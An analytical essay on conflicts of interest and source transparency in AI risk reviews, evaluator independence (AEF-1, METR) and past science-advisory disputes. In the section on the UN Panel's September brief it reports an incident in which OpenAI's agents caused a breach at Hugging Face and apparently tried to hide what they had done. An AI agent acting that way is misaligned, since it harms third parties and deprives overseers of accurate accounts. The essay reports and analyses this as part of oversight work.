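Kahl objects to how institutions check such roles. Contract officials look at the contract, grant panels look at applications, and those making an appointment look at the candidate's suitability. All of them can follow their rules without anyone considering how the roles affect each other. Kahl proposes only that each institution consider an expert's other roles where they bear on the job it is giving out, instead of assuming that somebody else has done so. Kahl doesn't want a global supervisor of experts.

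This is a modest request, and it seems even more reasonable in the British case, where one institution has several of the roles. The UK's AI Security Institute hosts the report's secretariat and also runs the Alignment Project, so it can't plausibly claim that it didn't know what either was doing.

Some other overlaps are less direct. The UK AI Security Institute names 16 backers of the Alignment Project on the fund's website, including the Canadian institute whose advisers Bengio chairs, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whose products both reviews assess. Bengio therefore leads a project with money from a fund that these companies support. The tie is remote, since the backers contribute to a common programme, but it is the kind that a declaration of interests is meant to disclose. There is no sign that it has made either review gentler. In its September brief on the OpenAI incident,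 the UN Panel criticised the company's basic cybersecurity.

Kahl also raises a more speculative worry, that later bodies may have relied on Bengio's earlier appointments rather than their own judgement when they chose him. When the UK government appointed him to chair the report, for example, it cited his membership of a UN advisory board as a credential. Kahl accepts that the public record doesn't show how later bodies made their choice. The question matters because a reader might take five appointments as five separate endorsements.

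### The grant to LawZero

The Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. According to Kahl, by February 2026 it had £27 million and was funding 60 projects, including one that Bengio leads at LawZero. The government announced this project and said that Bengio founded LawZero, so it did not conceal the connection.

In October 2026 the government was asked in the House of Lords what part the fund's advisory board plays in funding decisions, what interests its members had declared, what recusal arrangements applied in the first round, and how much LawZero had received. Kahl's essay gives the government's answers about the board's role and LawZero's funding. The board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". LawZero was awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads, as a grant to the organisation and not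 a payment to Bengio.

The fund's £27 million averages £450,000 across the 60 projects. LawZero's maximum is above that average, but the amount is not evidence of special treatment.

The separation between the board and the grant decisions is an important safeguard because it meant Bengio did not help choose his own project. But advisers can also affect a competition earlier, when its topics are chosen. The UK government described the programme at its launch as "guided by" the advisory board. The fund launched and opened for applications on 30 July 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* page. Kahl notes that the government announced the board the same day.

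The institute may have consulted the advisers privately before the launch, in which case a future applicant could have helped to shape the call for proposals. If it did not consult them, they did not really guide the first call, and the government could largely settle the concern about the call by saying so.

The minister's answer did not cover declarations and recusals, though there may have been some. The question also concerns people other than Bengio. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the board includes Zico Kolter, who is also on OpenAI's board. OpenAI is one of the fund's backers, and many of the projects could affect how companies like it have to build their systems.

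A few weeks earlier, the government had disclosed much more about Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic. McDonald told a Commons committee the terms of Clifford's recusal, which senior official had agreed them, and that officials had applied the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies.

One explanation for the difference is pressure from a committee chair and the press, who had pursued the Clifford case for weeks. Another is that the rules are unclear. An adviser to a research fund does not obviously count as a board member of a public body. Kahl likewise finds it unresolved whether the government's guidance on grant competitions, which warns against tailoring a scheme to particular applicants, applies to the Alignment Project's advisers. If no code covers these advisers, the minister may have had nothing to report.

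The grant is a relevant interest for readers of the two reviews, and it could influence Bengio in more than one direction. LawZero works on AI safety, so concern about AI risk probably helps it raise money, but some of the fund's backers are companies that would rather not see their products described as dangerous. Bengio was publicly warning about advanced AI well before LawZero received the grant, so the grant is a poor explanation for his views. In the IPCC's terms, those views are a bias, and the remedy is to include colleagues who disagree with him.

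### Employers and interests on the UN Panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has stronger rules than the International AI Safety Report because its members must disclose their interests. According to the Panel's FAQ, this duty covers financial, professional or personal interests "that could create a conflict of interest". Members must therefore judge for themselves which interests could create a conflict before anyone else sees the information. The IPCC's first disclosure form had the same weakness.

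According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interests before nomination and agreed on mitigation where necessary, including recusal. Kahl presents this as an example of how to handle interests well, and it compares favourably with the British record.

But the answers on the Panel's site don't specify who judges a member's interests after appointment or whether anyone will publish the results. If some members agreed to recuse themselves, readers of the July 2026 report can't tell which passages they didn't work on.

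The UN's public web page, *Panel Members*, has a photograph and short biography of each of the 40 members. The biographies are quite informative about employers. Five members work for large companies: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. At least five more founded, co-founded or run smaller firms in AI or data, such as Multiverse Computing and Lelapa AI. Others have government roles, including Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

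When António Guterres presented the list to reporters on 4 February 2026, however, he described the members as serving in a personal capacity, "independent of any government, company, or institution" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). This is wrong as a description of their jobs, at least for the five. It makes sense only if it means that members should take no instructions from their employers. They may well behave that way, but a biography can't show whether they do.

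The biographies also leave out things a declaration would cover. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory, but the page doesn't indicate whether he still owns shares in Alibaba. Leslie Teo serves on "multiple boards", which the page doesn't name. Bengio's entry mentions LawZero and Mila but not the British contracts or the grant. These omissions are no reason to suspect the three contributors, and each could be filled with one line.

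Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University noted that the Panel's first report included no declarations of individual members' interests. They want the Panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for recusal. They preferred the model of the European Medicines Agency's public database to that of the IPCC's confidential forms, because the Panel itself warns about concentrated power in AI. Their article names their own main funders, the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The UN's page does not consistently name the main funders of the Panel's members.

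They also raised a concern that would remain even if members declared their interests. The report gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and they observed that these emphases match the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but they wanted the Panel to explain how it had chosen and ranked its topics.

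This complaint about bias is a fair one to raise about any panel. But the match between the topics and the members' research is weak evidence that the members imposed their interests, since people tend to research what they think is important, and the UN presumably chose them partly for that research. Publishing the reason for choosing each topic would help more here than listing the members' shareholdings.

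### Two challenges to the UN's choices

The first challenge came from Ukraine, which was concerned that a Russian nominee might have a conflict of interest. According to Digital Watch, Ukraine supported the Panel itself. But the General Assembly approved all 40 appointments in a single recorded vote, so Ukraine could not oppose one nominee without withholding support from the other 39, and it abstained.

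Digital Watch's summary of the debate doesn't name the expert or describe the conflict of interest. Ukraine is at war with Russia and might object to any Russian nominee, but it might also have known about a specific and serious tie. Had the UN published declarations before the vote, other states could have judged the objection on its merits. Had it invited public comments on proposed experts, as the World Health Organization does, the matter would have come up earlier, while the Secretary-General could still change the list.

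The second challenge concerned money. On 25 September 2026 the British investigative newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). The article alleged that the Panel has "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", and named the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The acknowledgement of conflicts of interest in the article's title is less damning than it sounds. It would be surprising if none of the panel's 40 AI experts had a conflict, and a disclosure system that found none would be suspect. The important questions are whose conflicts they were, whether the UN knew of them before the newspaper asked, and what it had done about them.

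A tie to a donor is weaker than a tie to a company, and it is unclear which way it would bias a contributor, so the allegation is not evidence that any finding was slanted. But the UN would have been in a much better position if readers could have looked up the ties before a journalist presented them as a discovery.

### Public declarations under the EU's AI Act

The EU has the strictest written rule. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Besides reviewing evidence, panel members can formally alert the office to a model that they think poses a systemic risk. An alert could lead to an investigation of a company, so the members' interests matter more than they would in a review that makes no recommendations.

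Article 68 of the Act requires the experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each expert must draw up a declaration of interests, which must be made public. The AI Office must set up procedures to manage and prevent conflicts of interest.

The EU's requirement of independence from providers would disqualify the five UN Panel members who work for large companies, since all of those companies provide AI systems. These members know how companies work from the inside, but a company could more easily accuse them of favouring a rival than it could the EU's experts. The EU's choice seems right for a body that can trigger enforcement, but the better choice is less clear for a panel that only summarises research.

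Article 68 of the Act doesn't specify how far back a declaration of interests must go, whether it must include amounts, or how to treat research grants. A published declaration could be detailed or only one line long, so publication alone won't show whether the rule works.

If Kahl's list is right, Bengio has to make a public declaration as a member of the EU's panel. Many of the ties relevant to that panel are also relevant to the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel. The organisers of those reviews could link to his declaration, which would take little effort and would partly solve Kahl's problem of institutions that each see only one role. They could do the same for any other expert who serves on more than one of these bodies.

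### Eric Schmidt and the US commission on AI

The United States had a similar dispute before either of the current reviews existed. In 2018 Congress created the 15-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and the other members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Unlike the two current reviews, the commission made recommendations. In its final report of March 2021, it urged the government to increase spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

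At first, the commission did much of its work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group in Washington, sued for access in 2019. That December, a federal judge ruled that the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020, the judge ruled that it also had to follow the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and public records. The commission then began holding meetings that the public could watch online.

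Schmidt's investments became widely known in October 2022, a year after the commission had closed, when the broadcaster CNBC reported that he had invested in AI start-ups while he was chair. CNBC also reported that venture capital firms he had helped to finance had made dozens more investments in AI companies. It found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule or law, and his spokeswoman said he had followed all the rules.

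Under the IPCC's definition, Schmidt's investments would count as at least a potential conflict. The commission was recommending large public spending on AI while he, as its chair, was buying stakes in the field, though it is hard to say how much any one start-up could expect to gain. Congress had wanted people from industry, so it had reason to expect that Schmidt would have money in AI. But neither Congress nor the public had a current list of his holdings to compare with the recommendations.

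The lawsuit and the investments also show that a review can open its records without disclosing its members' interests. Anyone could have watched the commission's later meetings in full without learning what its chair owned. Declarations of interest likewise don't reveal what a panel discussed, so Tucker and colleagues were right to ask the UN Panel for both its deliberations and its members' declarations.

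### What is collected, who judges it and what the public sees

The table leaves out the American commission, which no longer exists. It lists the Mila contract and the Alignment Project separately from the International AI Safety Report, because different rules apply to them even though the same department is responsible for all three.

| | What the organisers collect | Who judges it | What the public sees |
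| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | Affiliations; the 2024 principles require no declarations | The principles name nobody | Names and affiliations |
| Mila contract of 2025 | A conflicts assessment | DSIT | Confirmation that the assessment exists |
| Alignment Project's advisory board | The minister did not say | The minister did not say | The advisers' names and the size of the LawZero grant |
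| UN Panel | Members' financial, professional and personal interests | The UN before nomination, according to Kahl; its public answers name nobody for the period since | Short biographies with most members' employers |
| EU scientific panel | A declaration from each expert | The AI Office manages conflicts | The declarations, if the Commission follows the Act |

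## Showing which sources a review relies on

Declarations of interests cover the people who write a review, but most of the review's evidence comes from other people's work. A review is open about that work at the most basic level if readers can see which source it relies on for each claim. It is better if they can also obtain the source and check that it supports the claim, and better still if they can tell who produced the source and what stake those people had in the result.

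An ordinary reference list shows readers which sources a review relies on, but paywalls, dead links and secrecy can prevent readers from obtaining them. A reference gives the authors' names but not their employers or funders, so readers usually have to do some research to find out what interests the authors have.

### The Himalayan glaciers

The Asia chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. This was badly wrong, since large glaciers take far longer to melt. The chapter's source was grey literature, a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. WWF had taken the date from a 1999 New Scientist article, which reported a glaciologist's opinion and not a published study.

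The passage was quite transparent. Anyone could see that it relied on WWF, download WWF's report, and know that WWF campaigns on climate change. This did not prevent the error, which took more than two years to become widely known. But once people looked, they could trace the date back to the magazine in two steps.

Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication. In its 2010 review of the IPCC, the InterAcademy Council concluded that the authors had not considered such comments carefully enough. It recommended clearer guidance on which sources were unacceptable, and a label in the report for material that had not been peer-reviewed.

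The IPCC changed its rules in May 2011. Authors must critically assess any source that no journal has peer-reviewed, use it only if it is scientifically and technically valid, and make it available to reviewers. They may not use blogs, social media or broadcasts as sources, and generally may not use newspapers or magazines. The IPCC also set up a procedure for correcting errors, and members of the public can report them.

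The rule on magazines would not have caught the glacier error, because the authors cited WWF and not New Scientist. The duty to assess the source probably would have, since WWF named the New Scientist article it relied on.

### Company documents in the International AI Safety Report

Reviewers of AI risk can't be as choosy about sources as climate scientists, who have decades of journal articles to draw on. Much of what outsiders know about a new AI model comes from the company that built it, often from a "system card" or "model card" it publishes with the model. Reviewers who excluded these documents could say little about the latest systems.

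These documents are usually free online and so easier to obtain than many journal articles, but they sometimes change. Reference 39 in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report is the home page of Manus, which makes an AI agent. Anyone who follows the link later will find whatever the company has put there since. In the UK government's 2025 edition, the entry for the system card of OpenAI's GPT-4V links to the card for a different model, GPT-4o. The report's team could preserve the pages it cites, and would probably notice wrong links, by storing a dated copy of every web source.

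Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk next to "industry-affiliated references" in the 2026 list. A paper counts as one if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for such companies. Readers can use the asterisks to spot most of these companies' work without looking up every author.

Of the first 40 references, 31 have the asterisk. Most of these references describe AI models and systems, and the obvious source for what GPT-5 is and does is OpenAI. Among references 41 to 203, only 44 (27%) have the asterisk, and even these mostly support the background chapter rather than the chapters on risk.

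How the writers use each document matters more than the total. OpenAI is a good source for when it released a model and whether the model accepts images, but a weaker source for how well the model's safeguards work. The asterisk does not distinguish between these uses. Naming the source in the sentence is more helpful. For example, in their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues attribute evidence that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations to "security analyses by AI companies".

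The asterisk also doesn't mean that a paper is poor or that its findings make the industry look good. An OpenAI paper on why language models make things up and an Apple paper on the limits of their mathematical reasoning both have one.

### Does the list follow its own rule?

Six references show that it doesn't always. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current AI models. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) presented a model that can direct robots. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) described a system that predicts the shapes of molecules. All three appear to be Google papers.

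Two others look mainly academic or non-profit: *Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024), about an open model for controlling robots, and *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), about a system that summarises scientific papers. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues for more rigorous testing of AI, and its authors are evenly split between companies and universities.

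| Source | Reference number | Form cited | Authors at AI companies | Asterisk due under the printed rule | Asterisk in the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driess and colleagues | 26 | Conference paper | 21 of 22 | Yes | No |
| Abramson and colleagues | 27 | Journal article | Most | Yes | No |
| Vaswani and colleagues | 43 | Conference paper | 6 of 8 | Yes | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 24 | Preprint | 3 of 19 | No | Yes |
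| Asai and colleagues | 36 | Preprint | 4 of 25 | No | Yes |
| Weidinger and colleagues | 186 | Preprint | 5 of 10 | No | Yes |

(The other two authors of the transformer paper also did the work at Google, according to its footnotes.)

The six are not a random sample. Most of the asterisks in the list look right, because they are next to companies' own documents.

The 2025 edition's rule would explain four of the six. It gave an asterisk to company reports and to preprints with "at least 50%" of their authors at for-profit AI companies. Under that rule, a paper in a journal or conference proceedings gets no asterisk unless a company published it, while a preprint with exactly half its authors at such companies gets one. The UK government's edition added that the marking relied on listed affiliations and "should not be considered exhaustive". The team may have kept using the 2025 rule but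 printed a simpler one.

Two neighbouring entries fit this explanation. Reference 63, OpenAI's 2022 conference paper on training models with human feedback, has no asterisk, while reference 64, an Anthropic preprint from the same year on the same technique, has one. Neither rule explains the asterisks on Octo and OpenScholar, which may be mistakes in a very long list.

Missing asterisks are worse than stray ones, because a reader may take an unmarked source to be independent. The omission hardly matters for the transformer paper, since so many researchers have built on it. It matters more for references 118 and 119, also unmarked, in which Google researchers report in Nature on how well the company's own AI diagnoses patients. Peer review may well have improved these papers, but Google still had an interest in the results.

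The easiest fix would be to apply the printed rule to every paper, wherever it appeared. The team could also publish the number of company authors it counted for each reference, so that readers could correct mistakes.

### What a count of authors misses

Even if applied perfectly, the rule would miss a good deal of company involvement. As worded, it means the paper by Weidinger and colleagues should have no asterisk, although its authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and Hugging Face. One more company author would change the result. Any threshold has this problem, which printing a number next to the reference would avoid.

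Counting affiliations also makes them look more clear-cut than they are. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, is listed under Google on PaLM-E and under the University of California, Berkeley on Octo. Three of the four OpenScholar authors who list Meta also list the University of Washington. People also change affiliations. At least three of Octo's authors, including its first author, also co-wrote reference 152, a 2025 paper from the company Physical Intelligence.

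The asterisk doesn't mark sources linked to the review's own writers. At least eight of the first 203 references come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and one of its staff, Anson Ho, is in the review's writing group. Citing Epoch AI's work isn't improper, since it collects data that few others do, and the IPCC's authors often assess their own work. But readers learn of the connection only if they compare the contributor list with the references.

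The largest gap is that the asterisks don't show funding. A university team may test a model with free credits from its developer, and a non-profit evaluator may depend on grants from a donor who owns shares in AI companies. Neither would get an asterisk. Weidinger and colleagues report that running Stanford's HELM benchmark once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the researchers use theirs free of charge. Researchers who pay such fees have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

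Checking the funders of every reference would take far too long, but the writers could check them for the few dozen sources behind their main findings. They could add a second symbol to each source for which a company under assessment had supplied money, credits or special access.

### Developers' evidence at the UN Panel

The UN Panel faces the same problem. In its July 2026 report, it warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. But Tucker and colleagues objected that the Panel's claims about what AI can do "rest heavily on developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. They argued that the Panel can't call self-assessment a structural weakness and then rely on it without explaining how the Panel corrects for that weakness.

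The Panel can consistently use evidence after warning of its weaknesses, especially if nothing better exists. The objection is right, though, that the Panel should explain how it corrects for them, because no single correction would work. A company that wants customers has a reason to overstate how well its model writes software, and may have a reason to understate how much the same model would help someone build a weapon. The Panel would have to consider each claim separately and tell readers whether anyone outside the company had repeated the test.

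*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evidence companies publish rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether the conclusions hold more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. When companies let outsiders see more, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Bengio and several writers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report are among the paper's many co-authors. Authorship did not imply agreement with every claim, but the people leading both reviews are surely aware of the problem.

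The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised on the web page for its *Preliminary Report* to deepen its evidence base through consultations and work with other scientists. That should help it find outside evidence where it exists. But for many questions about unreleased models, there may be no outside evidence that a review can publish.

### The sources of the September brief

The UN Panel's brief on the OpenAI incident is an extreme case because nearly all the direct evidence comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, which were involved in the incident or had special access.

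Readers can use the list of sources on the brief's web page to see roughly where the evidence came from and consider what each source has at stake. OpenAI's agents caused the breach, so the company has a reason to present it as contained and well understood. Hugging Face, a victim of the breach, may want to show that it responded well, but it has little reason to protect OpenAI. Readers can therefore be fairly confident of facts that both companies agree on. METR was not a party to the breach, but it needs AI companies' cooperation for much of its work.

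Readers need to know, for each claim, whether it depends on OpenAI's word alone, and a general list of sources can't show that. This matters most for the finding that the agents tried to hide what they had done, because the best evidence for it is probably in OpenAI's own records, which outsiders can't search.

In its September press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that the brief separates what the incident shows from how similar mechanisms might lead to worse outcomes in more capable agents. This is good practice because only the first part depends mainly on the companies' accounts. The Panel released the text as an "advance unedited version", so the final version could still include a short table matching each fact about the incident to its source.

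### The AEF-1 standard for outside evaluators

The reviews already use the obvious alternative to company evidence, which is work by outside evaluators such as METR. At least four of the first 203 references in the 2026 International AI Safety Report are METR's. One of the report's key findings, that AI agents can reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, probably comes from METR's measurements. None of the METR references has an asterisk. That is correct under the rule, because METR is a non-profit and not an AI company, but the missing asterisk doesn't establish how independent METR is.

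The evaluators have tried to define independence themselves. METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September about evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 100 people signed it. The letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. It also says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment may depend on what they find.

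A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out similar criteria. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, and METR was to publish the results of its risk assessments.

The Forum's fuller standard, AEF-1, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. It requires that the company under evaluation had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed any relevant potential conflicts of interest.

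### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman made the most detailed criticism in two blog posts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, posted on 28 November, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the ties between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that these charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on AI risk. The chief executive of one evaluator, Guidelight, had previously advised OpenAI and worked for a charity linked to the movement.

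Bak-Coleman applied METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asked readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies in place of AI companies, and a charity between the oil companies and their inspectors.

He expected people to reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles and that former company staff have sold theirs. He answered that he was concerned about the structure and how it looks to the public, not anyone's intentions. He has a point about the donated shares. A donor who gives shares away can no longer profit from them, but a charity that holds them has more to spend when the price rises, and so do the evaluators it supports.

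The comparison with oil is weaker because oil companies don't usually have investors who pay for research into whether oil will destroy humanity. It is therefore less clear which way AI donors would push an evaluator. The evidence on sponsorship in medicine doesn't help much, since it concerns companies that pay for studies of their own products. Bak-Coleman showed that the ties exist, but not that they changed a result.

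Other critics have objected to evaluators' ties for different reasons. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported for Axios that critics had attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thought METR was too close to AI companies. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges praised METR's candour but argued that an accountant with such ties to a company might have to decline to audit it.

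People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1, and he wrote about that next. On 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argued that the standard was full of loopholes:

- **Jobs.** The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors. It has no question about a job that ended last month, past consulting or a pending offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about the previous 48 months.
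- **Competitors.** The standard rules out control by the company under evaluation but not by its rivals, though the evaluator must disclose any equity that a rival holds.
- **Future access.** An evaluator may go easy on a company in the hope that it will invite them back.
- **Donors.** An evaluator's funders can have stakes in AI companies that nobody discloses.

In Bak-Coleman's best example, one of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR in November 2026 was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer was accurate, but the question was too narrow to cover job talks. Bak-Coleman found the information in the disclosures section of METR's own report. METR deserves credit for disclosing more than the checklist required, but a less careful evaluator could have given the same "No" without mentioning the talks.

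The example about competitors was more tentative. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledged that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He would presumably prefer something like the practice of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

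AEF-1 partly addresses most of this through its general duty to disclose potential conflicts of interest, which could cover a job offer, a former employer or a donor's shares. Bak-Coleman claimed only that no specific question on the checklist would catch them. But general questions have worked poorly before, as the IPCC found with its first disclosure form. The Forum could add questions about the last four years, pending offers and funders' shareholdings in less than a page.

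Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of the evaluators METR and Transluce, go further and recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. Long cooling-off periods would make qualified auditors harder to find in a small field, because people who have worked at an AI company are often the ones who know how to test its models.

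There was no sign of a public reply from the Forum by 5 December, but that was only two days after the second post. The reviews' writers need not wait for a better standard. When they rely on an evaluator for an important finding, they can ask who funds it, what access the company gave it, and whether any of its staff on the project had recently worked for the company or applied for a job there. They could print the answers next to the finding in two or three lines.

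## How biosecurity reviews handled interests and secret evidence

A review can list an evaluator's ties next to a finding only if it can publish the finding. Reviewers of dangerous biology have often been unable to publish theirs, because some of their evidence is classified and some is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published. Over the past 15 years they have tried several arrangements, each of which let outsiders check different things.

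### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) has advised the US government since 2005 on biological research that people could use for harm as well as good. Its voting members are outside experts. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, supplies its staff.

In autumn 2011 the board reviewed two unpublished papers on whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could become transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had led one study and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin the other. The board thought the general result mattered for public health but feared that the details would help someone misuse it. In December it recommended publishing both papers without those details. Only vetted experts would get the full data and methods, according to Maher's *Bias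 Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

Three months later the NSABB changed its advice. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) technical meeting had discussed further unpublished data, and both authors had then revised their papers. The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. It recommended unanimously that Kawaoka's paper be published in full and, by 12 votes to 6, that the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper be published after some scientific clarifications.

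NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both votes and each side's reasons. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that they might help people who monitor flu, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse directly and that its benefits would be slow to arrive. These reasons show that the members disagreed about a technical question as well as how to weigh risks against benefits. This is a much better record of dissent than the UN Panel's all-or-nothing sign-off allowed in 2026.

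NIH accepted the advice on 20 April, but the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). A national review can settle only its own government's objections.

### A complaint that the meeting was tilted

Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. On 12 April he sent Amy Patterson, an NIH official, a six-page letter, which somebody leaked. He believed that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", but added that he wasn't suggesting a sinister motive. Patterson replied on 25 April.

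The table draws on Maher's article and two 2012 reports from CIDRAP News, *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* and *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Osterholm's own centre publishes CIDRAP News, and both reports disclose the connection.

| Osterholm's complaint | Patterson's reply | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agenda was one-sided | Staff sent members a draft on 21 March and found no comments from him | The agenda and the list of speakers |
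| Experts who spoke on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves | The board's members are experts, chosen for their impartial advice | The speakers' declarations of interests |
| Officials did not invite the disinterested experts he had recommended | NIH received no suggestions from him | The emails |
| Nobody who worked on frontline monitoring of the virus spoke | An agriculture official and a senior WHO official covered the subject | The speakers' CVs |
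| The classified briefing was incomplete and "useless" | Many members found it "thorough and helpful", but she could not discuss its contents | The briefing |

Patterson's point about the draft agenda is fair, since a member who thinks a meeting is lopsided should object beforehand if he can. She also noted that Osterholm had presented some of the views he said were missing. But her answer about the speakers doesn't address the objection, because impartial board members can still get a skewed picture from technical experts whose research depends on the decision.

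The dispute over the briefing is the hardest to judge from outside, and the two accounts may not conflict. Osterholm complained mostly about what the briefers left out, including the risk that irresponsible scientists would repeat the work without proper precautions. The members who praised the briefing may have been thinking of the topics it did cover. The government could have published a list of the questions the briefers addressed, without revealing the answers, so that outsiders could judge whether the list had gaps.

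Osterholm also objected to the choice the board faced. Officials had concluded that restricting the full papers to vetted experts would be too difficult, and Maher reports that this effectively left members with a vote between full publication and none. The choice proved slightly wider, because the majority asked for changes to Fouchier's paper and advised him not to add certain information. Still, members who had favoured a middle course in December could no longer vote for it in March. Both the majority and the minority wrote that the country critically needed a way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them.

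NIH also had an interest of its own, since it had funded both papers, according to its statement on the review. Under the *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012), which the Department of Health and Human Services renewed a few days after the vote, an NIH employee prepares and approves every agenda. So the agency that had paid for the studies decided who would speak about them. This doesn't show that the agenda was biased, but it is a reason to have another department run such a meeting, or at least to let the board's chair choose the speakers.

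### Confidential forms and closed doors

Voting members of the NSABB are "special government employees", outside experts who serve the government part-time and are subject to federal ethics rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) sets out two systems of financial disclosure, one public and one confidential. Senior officials file public reports. Members of advisory committees generally file confidential reports with the agency they advise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure by Federal Officials and Publication of Disclosure Reports*.

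A member normally may not take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers* allows the agency to waive this ban for an advisory committee member if it certifies that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. The public can request a copy of a waiver, although the agency may withhold parts of it. The US National Academies make similar exceptions but must post them on their website, so readers don't need to know to ask for them.

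Officials remind members of the rules when the board meets. NSABB (2016) records one such reminder in January 2016, and NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) show officials asking members to disclose personal and professional conflicts as well as financial ones. Members should recuse themselves even if an issue only appears to affect their interests. Outsiders can see that the reminder took place and can find members' employers on the roster, but they cannot see what anyone declared in response.

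These rules apply to members, not to outside experts who only give a talk, so they would not have caught the problem Osterholm described. NIH could have asked each speaker for a two-line declaration of interests and printed it with the agenda, so that members would have known who had a stake, even at a closed meeting.

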